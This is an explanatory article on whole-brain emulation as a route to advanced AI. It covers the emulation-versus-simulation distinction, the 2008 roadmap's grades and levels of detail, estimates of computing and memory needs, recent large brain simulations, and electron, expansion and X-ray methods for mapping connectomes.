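# Whole-Brain Emulation and Cognitive Emulation as Routes to Advanced AI

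## What whole-brain emulation is

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", means scanning a brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that behaves as the original does because the same processes go on inside it. Nobody has yet built a complete and faithful emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have discussed emulation for decades as a possible route to human-level artificial intelligence, since a working copy of a human brain could do what the original could, and engineers might be able to make one without first having a theory of intelligence. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the technical plan whose vocabulary the field still uses.

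Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. That signal is usually a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which the neuron either fires in full or does not fire at all. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, most often by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and learning and memory depend on the rules governing these changes, called plasticity rules. A connectome is a complete map of the synaptic connections between neurons. Biologists published the first in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and by 2025 they had finished one for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared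 with about 70 million in a mouse.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means making one machine do another's work by reproducing the other's low-level operations. An emulator of an old games console copies the contents of the console's memory and the steps of its processor, but not the voltages in its chips. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating one. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the system's internal processes. An emulation produces those outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

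Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict version. Let x(t) stand for everything relevant about the brain's state at moment t. The state changes by a rule f, under the influence of inputs I, and yields outputs O by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X, its own rule of change F and its own output rule G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once we allow for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (The relabelling is there because a number in a computer's memory is not a voltage across a membrane. It only has to play the same part.)

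An emulation of a real brain probably cannot meet this standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then do something the original might well have done, though perhaps not what the original actually did.

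The distinction can sound scholastic until one tries it on a case. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It learns the writer's style and opinions and can produce new entries that friends would find convincing. Then someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. The language model will most likely make up a plausible answer, because nothing in its training data bears on the question. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the physical trace of that memory and could draw on it, or report that there was none. (It would be no more reliable than the writer, of course. If she misremembers her childhood, so will a faithful copy.)

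Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that even a recording of a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime would contain under 200 trillion bits. The brain has at least 100 trillion synaptic strengths, distributed among about 10²² possible connections. The recording would therefore supply less than two bits per synapse, and some of those bits would be needed to identify which connections exist. This is a good argument that a record of behaviour cannot fully specify the brain that produced it. It is a weaker argument against imitation, since a model given enough of someone's writing may imitate that person very well in situations the writing covers.

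Even specialists have not settled on how to use these terms. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 project, describes language models as highly successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). In a later essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he says they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. By the definition above, they are simulations at most, because they match some human outputs by other means.

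Much modelling that uses real brain data is also not whole-brain emulation. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that it will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. One of the imaging methods, functional MRI, tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot pick out single neurons. A model trained this way might predict patterns of brain activity well without containing a copy of anyone's neural wiring.

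### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three tasks. The first is to scan a brain, which in practice means a dead one. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices finely enough to show individual synapses. The second task is to turn the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the parameters that govern each cell's behaviour. The result is a database of the brain's parts. The third task is to run the model on a computer, which updates the state of every part from moment to moment based on the states of its neighbours. The computer must also give the model some kind of body to move and surroundings to sense.

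The 2025 division differs slightly because Zanichelli and colleagues list recording the activity of living brains as a separate capability, alongside mapping structure and building the model. A wiring diagram does not show how fast a given neuron fires or how strongly a given synapse acts. Recordings help to determine these values and provide data for checking the finished model. The 2008 plan relied more on inferring the values from the scan.

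The plan was attractive because it seemed to require little understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge. Suppose that rhythmic activity across many neurons binds a colour and a shape into the perception of one object. The modellers would not have to know this. If they got the neurons and connections right, the rhythms and their effects would appear by themselves. On this view, a team could know everything about the parts and their interactions, run the model, and still not know how it produces intelligence.

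The argument depends on the assumption that whatever matters in brain activity is computable, and even a computable process may require too much computation to run in practice. Emulation also requires some understanding of the brain. Researchers would need to decide which features of the tissue to scan, and know enough about normal brain activity to recognise when the model has gone wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this, but claim that the understanding required falls far short of a theory of the mind.

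Emulation has lost some of its appeal since 2008. Advocates could then contrast its well-defined goal with artificial intelligence, where nobody could measure the distance to success. AI trained by machine learning has since surpassed people on many cognitive tasks, so copying a brain is no longer the only way to proceed without a theory of intelligence. Any remaining case for emulation as a route to advanced AI has to rest more on the kind of mind it would produce, including the hope that a copy of a human mind would be safer.

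### From early speculation to the 2025 reassessment

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants between lives. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and John Searle used similar stories as thought experiments about identity and consciousness, with little interest in whether anyone could build the technology.

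Technical proposals appeared in the late 1980s. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure that replaces a conscious patient's brain with software, neuron by neuron. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out what slicing and imaging a whole human brain with electron microscopes would require, and predicted that a full analysis of its cellular wiring was "only a few decades away". In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson concluded that wages and population would change dramatically once minds could be copied like files.

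Merkle and Hanson both attended a workshop on the subject that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. The organisers kept ethics, economics and the philosophy of mind off the agenda and asked what emulation would require of scanning, computing and neurobiology. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a paper circulated there. Because it is easy to be vague about a technology that exists only on paper, the roadmap adopted a rule from the writer Nick Szabo that anyone proposing such a technology should list its untested assumptions, together with experiments that could show them to be false.

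The Allen Institute (2026) notes in *How far are we from human brain simulation* that no one reviewed the field on that scale again for almost twenty years. (The institute is a neuroscience and biology research organisation in Seattle, and one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report.) In that report, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the rate at which instruments can gather data from living neurons had risen about a hundredfold since 2008, and that connectomics had progressed from the worm to the fly. But nobody had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and they estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

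Schons writes that running a human brain on a computer struck him as an absurd idea in 2023, and that he now thinks many of his readers will live to see it. The Allen Institute puts human emulation "a few decades away". Merkle made the same forecast in 1989 for mapping the brain's wiring alone, and the largest piece of human brain since imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. The methods have clearly improved, but the record of past forecasts is a reason to treat the dates as uncertain.

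### What would count as success

"A copy of a brain" could mean several things, and Sandberg and Bostrom sort them into grades.

| Grade | Name | What the builders have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional image of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
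| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with a good range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social-role emulation | A model that can do a person's job, or pass for that person among acquaintances |
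| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal-identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

Emulation proper begins at grade 3, and the earlier grades are preparation for it. The scale does not include partial emulations, which are working models of some region or function, though these could be useful in their own right. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a simple test of grade 5 for an animal, which is that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. Grade 6 has three parts, which raise separate questions rather than forming a single top level. Sandberg and Bostrom do not claim to know how these parts relate to one another, or whether an emulation that reached grade 5 would automatically have them, and they leave all three aside.

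The difference between grades 4 and 5 matters for AI. A species-generic human emulation (grade 4) would be a human-level AI, able to learn whatever people can learn. But copying a particular person whose judgement and character others already trust requires grade 5. Schons expects grade 4 to come first because no single brain is likely to yield enough data. Modellers will pool measurements from many individuals, so the result will not be a copy of any one of them.

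These grades mostly concern what a model can do. The 2025 authors added a test of how it is built, which they call a "minimal brain emulation", to mark the point at which a model stops being a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, give five conditions:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons. The website defines a whole brain as at least 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume; in the report itself, Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90 percent of neurons.
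- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome at the level of synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a unit that combines its inputs and fires but has no shape or internal parts.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

A model can meet all five conditions and still be poor, because its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original's activity and behaviour, is measured separately. None of the conditions requires plasticity, so a minimal emulation could be unable to form new memories, in which case it could never reach grade 4. Schons uses a stricter working definition, which no existing model satisfies. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, the chemical systems that adjust whole groups of neurons at once, and a virtual body.

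Cognitive emulation is a proposal to build AI systems that reproduce human ways of reasoning in steps people can understand, regardless of the hardware or code used. Unlike whole-brain emulation, it does not involve simulating neurons.

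## How much detail an emulation must copy

Emulation is possible only if a copy can include enough detail to behave like the original brain without including so much that no computer can run it. Nobody yet knows what level of detail would meet both conditions, or whether any would.

### Scale separation

A system has scale separation when its large or slow features do not depend on the particulars of its small or fast ones. A modeller can then replace the fine detail with summary rules without changing the behaviour that matters. Computers have this property by design. The voltages in a chip fluctuate, but as long as each stays on the right side of a threshold, the same bits come out, so an emulator of an old games console can ignore the fluctuations. Sandberg and Bostrom give the laser as an example from physics. Vast numbers of atoms interact with the light inside it, yet a few large-scale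 quantities are enough to predict how the light grows and fades. Their example of a system without scale separation is turbulent fluid, where predicting the large eddies requires computing the small ones too.

Whole-brain emulation would be out of reach if brains, like turbulent fluids, had no scale below which detail could be ignored. Any model coarser than the molecules would then omit something that affects the outcome, and a molecule-by-molecule model of a brain is far beyond any foreseeable computer. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and count scale separation, the existence of such a scale, among the project's key assumptions.

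In 2008 Houweling and Brecht showed that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. This seems to count against the assumption, because it means very small disturbances sometimes grow into different behaviour. But it is a problem mainly for models that average over many neurons, because a model that includes every neuron can represent one extra neuron firing. The result doesn't settle whether a model must also include detail inside each neuron.

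The separation might fall at any of several levels. It might lie at the synapse, if a simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change can replace the chemistry. It might lie a little lower, where modellers could track chemical concentrations and ignore individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that whole columns of cortical neurons could serve as the basic units. A cut-off at the level of atoms is also plausible, but useless in practice.

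### The ladder of levels

The 2008 roadmap arranges the options in eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the Oxford workshop. The table gives its estimates for a human brain running in real time. The years are its estimates of when a million dollars would first buy enough processing power. The first year in each pair is based on the pace at which supercomputers improve, and the second on the slower pace of ordinary machines.

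| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI | – | – | – |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | – | – |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
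| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
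| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | – | – | – |

Moving down the ladder costs computing power, and moving up it costs understanding. Chemists know a good deal about how molecules interact, whereas nobody can write down what a region of cortex computes. A model at level 1 would need the theory of intelligence that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. (Cognitive emulation, if it belongs on this ladder at all, belongs there.)

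Workshop participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6 in an informal poll. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or lower was probably necessary to capture everything that neurons compute. This was only loose agreement, because level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4.

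For a project with a billion dollars to spend, the roadmap set its dates 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the ordinary trend. That put level 4, which needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, in 2008 on the supercomputer trend and 2023 on the ordinary one. The American supercomputer El Capitan passed that speed in 2024, and machines of its class cost about $600 million, so the ordinary trend was about right and the supercomputer trend was about 15 years early.

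Researchers have made much less progress on which level of detail suffices. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question open and say that only experiments can settle it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then removing detail step by step until its behaviour changes. The level needed could differ between functions. A model of the next few seconds of brain activity may not need much chemistry, but learning involves about 200 chemical species at the synapse and, over longer periods, changes in gene activity. Much of that chemistry may be redundant machinery for a few basic operations, in which case simple plasticity rules could replace it, though nobody has shown that they can.

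### What a more detailed neuron costs

Most of the models that researchers run at the scale of a whole brain use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sits at level 4. It describes a neuron by a single changing quantity, the voltage u across its membrane:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

if u ≥ θ, the neuron spikes and u returns to u_reset

I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current pushes the voltage up. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, u_rest, at a pace set by the time constant τ, typically tens of milliseconds or less. Inputs therefore add up only when they arrive close together, before the earlier ones have faded. The equation does not describe the spike itself, so when the voltage reaches the threshold θ, the model just records a spike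 and resets the voltage.

A computer can simulate a millisecond of this model with about five arithmetic operations, but the model leaves out the neuron's shape and ion channels, and it cannot fire in bursts the way many real neurons do.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, does describe the spike. It treats the membrane as an electrical circuit in which sodium and potassium flow through separate channels that open and close with the voltage. Each kind of channel has its own equations, so the model tracks at least four changing quantities. At the time, calculating one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Sandberg and Bostrom use a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, in which simulating a neuron for one millisecond takes about 1,200 operations with Hodgkin-Huxley, 240 times as many as with leaky integrate-and-fire.

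Izhikevich had also devised a model of his own that reproduces slightly more of the known firing patterns than Hodgkin-Huxley for about 13 operations. Its two equations match the patterns without representing the channels that cause them. In the terms used earlier, a network of such neurons could be an emulation of the network while each neuron in it was only a simulation. That would be perfectly acceptable if the rest of the brain responds only to the spikes, and scale separation at this level means exactly that. (The saving is less secure than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the model's behaviour shifts with the size of the time step, and that accurate runs can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond.)

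Both kinds of model can still treat the neuron as a single point, but real dendrites also do some computing. A branch can produce a local spike, or respond strongly only when two inputs arrive together. Multi-compartment models capture this by dividing the neuron into compartments, each with its own channels, and letting current flow between neighbours. Simulating each compartment takes about as much computation as simulating a point neuron of the same type. The roadmap allowed for 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are often enough. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the roadmap's level 5 figure and recent ones.

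Modellers can also mix levels of detail. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons at its centre, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons that keep the edges of the detailed region from behaving oddly. Atom-by-atom simulation can help set the parameters of coarser models, but no one expects to run a whole neuron that way. It usually covers nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds to open.

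### What a human brain would need from a computer

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two cases. The first, which needs less computation, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The second uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. Both cases omit long-term plasticity, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons at once.

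The more computationally demanding case assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, each updated every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. A five-compartment neuron needs about 345 operations per update, so all the neurons together need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A synapse needs only about 8 operations per update, but there are roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron, so all the synapses together need 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98 percent of it.

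The H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, performs about 67 trillion operations a second on its general-purpose units, so the model would need about 210,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the requirement with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. This comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the peak figure is for special units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, as AI models require. The brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for a simulation to use those units well.

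Moving data from memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. A chip has to fetch a synapse's state from memory before it can update it. At 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 updates a second, the hardware must read 27 exabytes (27 billion gigabytes) every second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so keeping up would take nine million chips, and their arithmetic units would sit idle almost all the time. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has grown for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures in which peak arithmetic speed triples every two years, while memory speed grows 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips grows 1.4-fold.

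#### Updating only when a spike arrives

Most of those memory reads are unnecessary. Many neurons fire only about once a second, so a typical synapse has no spike to process in 9,999 updates out of 10,000. Between spikes, its state decays along a known curve. An event-driven program therefore leaves the synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates its decayed state in one step. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 a second under constant updating.

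Neurons benefit much less from event-driven updating. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an input every tenth of a millisecond on average, so it has to update about as often as before. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons also change continuously between inputs, and there is no simple formula for calculating their state at the next input. If the neurons keep their fixed steps and only the synapses become event-driven, the total falls 40-fold in theory, to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, nearly all of them for neurons. Managing the queue of spikes would offset some of that reduction, and more of it if the network is very active.

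Memory traffic falls even further, to around 11 petabytes a second. The machine's size then depends on the memory needed to store the synapses. At 16 bytes each, they take up 2.7 petabytes. The extra variables that plasticity rules require would roughly double this, and storing some numbers at half precision would bring it down again, so 3 to 5 petabytes is a reasonable range. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the machine would need 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

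Lower counts, of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, depend on compression. Forty thousand chips hold 3.2 petabytes, which is just about enough if values are stored at half precision. Ten thousand hold only 0.8 petabytes, so the builders would also have to delete about three-quarters of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after such pruning. It would be risky for a copy of a particular person, since some of what that person has learned may be stored in weak synapses.

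Using chips with more memory is a safer way to reduce the number of chips needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, which lowers the uncompressed count to between 10,000 and 17,000. El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory in a single machine, so existing hardware could store a human brain's state at this level of detail, though it would be expensive. If an emulation had to copy the metabolome, the roadmap's figure is 10²⁵ operations a second, about 700,000 times the five-compartment estimate, even before any event-driven savings.

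#### Why it would run at roughly human speed

The time step makes it difficult to run emulated minds thousands of times faster than their originals, as people sometimes imagine. Each tenth of a millisecond of brain time depends on the one before, so all the chips must finish a step and exchange their spikes before any can go far ahead. They have 100 microseconds per step when running in real time, 20 at five times real time, and 10 at ten times.

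With 20,000 H100s, each chip would simulate 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for those neurons alone would take about 11 microseconds per step at half precision. Five times real time is conceivable because it allows 20 microseconds per step, leaving 9 for synapses and communication. Ten times real time is not, because it allows only 10. Spreading the brain over 60,000 chips would cut the arithmetic to about 4 microseconds but would not reduce the time signals take to travel between chips.

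*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how messages travel across the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link, longer than the whole time allowed for a step at a hundred times real time. The messages average 357 bytes, but the network works efficiently only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending them one by one would use about 4 percent of its capacity.

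The time signals take to travel along real axons helps a little here. In this model, the average message is not due until 76 steps after the spike, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages and send them while the processors are busy with other work. But some messages are due on the next step, and these limit how fast the simulation can run.

Specialised hardware might change these limits. Intel's Hala Point, built from event-driven chips, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such machines to match the human brain's neuron count and more than 1,300 to match its synapse count. The artificial neurons would also be much simpler than the five-compartment kind.

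### The largest simulations so far

In 2005 Izhikevich ran a network of 100 billion simple neurons and a quadrillion synapses, more than most estimates for a human brain, on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of brain time took 50 days. The cluster could not have stored the wiring, so the program generated each connection when needed and then discarded it. Sandberg and Bostrom judged the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" for that reason.

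Supercomputers have since made such runs much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum, published in 2021, that ran on Japan's K computer with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 578 times slower than real time and reproduced firing rates seen in animals during a reflex that steadies the eyes. A Chinese team led by Wenlian Lu then simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. This simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Lu's team adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. Both models used point neurons and drew their wiring from statistics.

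CerebroSim, from September 2026, has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. Feng and colleagues measure its success by how well the work spreads across processors, and do not report how fast it runs relative to a living brain. Their figures show that arithmetic matters little. The run sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 1 percent of the hardware's peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

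CerebroSim's network is the size of a human brain, but its wiring is not copied from any individual. MRI scans divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks and provide the volume of grey matter in each block and the likelihood of connections between blocks. The program draws connections at random within those limits. An average block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and the data do not determine which of them connect to which. CerebroSim is therefore a simulation under the 2025 criteria, which require an accurate connectome for a minimal emulation. Its synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to set plasticity rules for a whole brain.

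The program can also use Izhikevich's older method of regenerating synapses from random seeds. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the baseline. An emulation of a real person could not make this saving, because the person's synapses were not generated from random seeds and would have to be stored one by one.

Simulations with more detailed neurons are much smaller. In November 2025 a team using Japan's Fugaku supercomputer simulated a whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is nearly a third of CerebroSim's rate for about one ten-thousandth as many neurons, but the comparison is rough because the two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to biological time.

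Researchers also have to run a model many times with different settings to fit it to a particular brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of coarser models, argues that spike-by-spike simulation still takes too much computation and is too hard to fit for this kind of work. Many researchers therefore continue to use population averages, at about level 3 of the ladder. This choice is practical and does not show that averages would be enough for an emulation. Fitting would be easier if modellers could start from measured connections, but no one has measured them for a whole human brain, or even a whole mouse brain.

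## Scanning a human brain

To map a brain's connections, researchers have to follow every axon from its cell body to its last synapse. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Tracing them reliably requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues note that at 20 nanometres per slice, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. If a few images in a row are spoiled, researchers can lose track of an axon and be unable to link its cell body to the cells it connects to.

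### From tissue to wiring diagram

Almost every existing connectome comes from electron microscopy, which forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light. As the animal dies, technicians pump chemicals through its brain to fix the tissue in place. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out.

The next step is to cut and image the tissue. In one common method, a diamond knife shaves off sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, a machine collects them on a long tape, and a microscope images them one by one. Other instruments image the face of the block, remove a thin layer with a knife or a beam of ions, and image the new surface. The ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, but it destroys each one. Sections on tape survive, so technicians can image one again if the first image is blurred, but sections can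 fold, warp or go missing.

Software aligns the images and traces the cells. One widely used tool, the flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel and works outwards, adding the neighbouring pixels that belong to the same cell. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons into one (a merge error). People then check and correct the traced shapes, which is called proofreading.

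Proofreading has been the most expensive step by far. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation working on cheaper methods, projected that a mouse connectome would cost more than the Human Genome Project, mainly because of this labour. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors left by the software. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year.

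That figure is out of date because the software is improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PATHFINDER, a 2025 AI system that raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images, which would reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Even with the same gain on the human sample, proofreading a whole brain would take about 1.8 million person-years. Human emulation therefore depends on automating proofreading almost completely, which nobody has yet done.

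### Enlarging the tissue

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells in fine detail but reveals little of their chemistry. Synapses with different receptors can look the same, and it is hard to tell from the images which ion channels a neuron has. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, can supply some of this information. Technicians embed the fixed tissue in a gel that swells in water, treat it to loosen the connections between its proteins, then add water. The gel expands and pulls the proteins apart. Structures too small for a light microscope become large enough to see, and fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins.

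In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli and colleagues used a technique named LICONN to show that the method could trace neurons densely. They enlarged a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, from roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre to 3.5 cubic millimetres. They could then follow the finest axons and identify single synapses with an ordinary type of laboratory microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the accuracy was comparable to that of electron microscopy. Labels in the same samples distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Other labels showed gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which electron microscopes often miss.

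Expansion microscopy is less mature than electron microscopy, and its samples are awkward to handle. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, warn that gels can distort over long distances or tear. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up before or after expansion and could lose tissue at every cut.

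Barcoding might make such losses less serious. It would give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software could match two fragments of a cell across a gap. But the markers come from genes that a virus delivers while the brain is alive. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would need nearly all of their neurons infected before death, and one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

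X-rays can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so the brain would need fewer cuts. Researchers have resolved single synapses this way, but only in small samples at synchrotrons, the large accelerators that produce intense X-rays. The SYNAPSE consortium plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Expanding the tissue first could in principle make synapses visible at that resolution. So far, *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reports an eightfold expansion that made cell bodies visible.

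### Why the brain cannot be alive

Every method that can map a whole brain's synapses destroys the brain, and non-destructive methods have far too little resolution. Unless the tissue is physically expanded, ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Brain tissue also scatters light, so these microscopes can distinguish individual cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. X-rays penetrate further, but the dose needed for synaptic detail damages tissue. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but is far too coarse, and electrodes can detect spikes from nearby cells but cannot show how those cells connect.

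A living brain also changes during the scan. Synapses can alter within minutes, but imaging even a cubic millimetre has taken months, so the early and late parts of the map would describe different states of the brain. Fixed tissue does not change during imaging. A human scan by any known method would therefore require the person to be dead, which raises questions about identity discussed later.

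### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Neurons | Proofread |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, nervous system (1986) | 300 | All |
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | About 140,000 | All |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | Over 166,000 | All |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | About 100,000 | In progress |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | About 120,000 | About 1,700 (1.4 percent) |
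| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex (2024) | About 16,000 | 104 at release (0.7 percent) |

Mapping the worm's wiring took 15 years. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens because their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory was not enough for the job. They also combined sections from several animals. This was reasonable for a worm, whose wiring varies little between individuals, but it would not work for copying a particular person. Biologists have since mapped about ten more worms, as well as the brain of a fruit fly larva and the nervous system of a larval marine worm.

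The female fly map began with 21 million electron microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The male map followed in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which *Cell* published in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the male map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It contains 125 million connections and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A complete map of a female's brain and nerve cord has also come out, so researchers can begin to compare individuals. The fully proofread zebrafish map is still to come.

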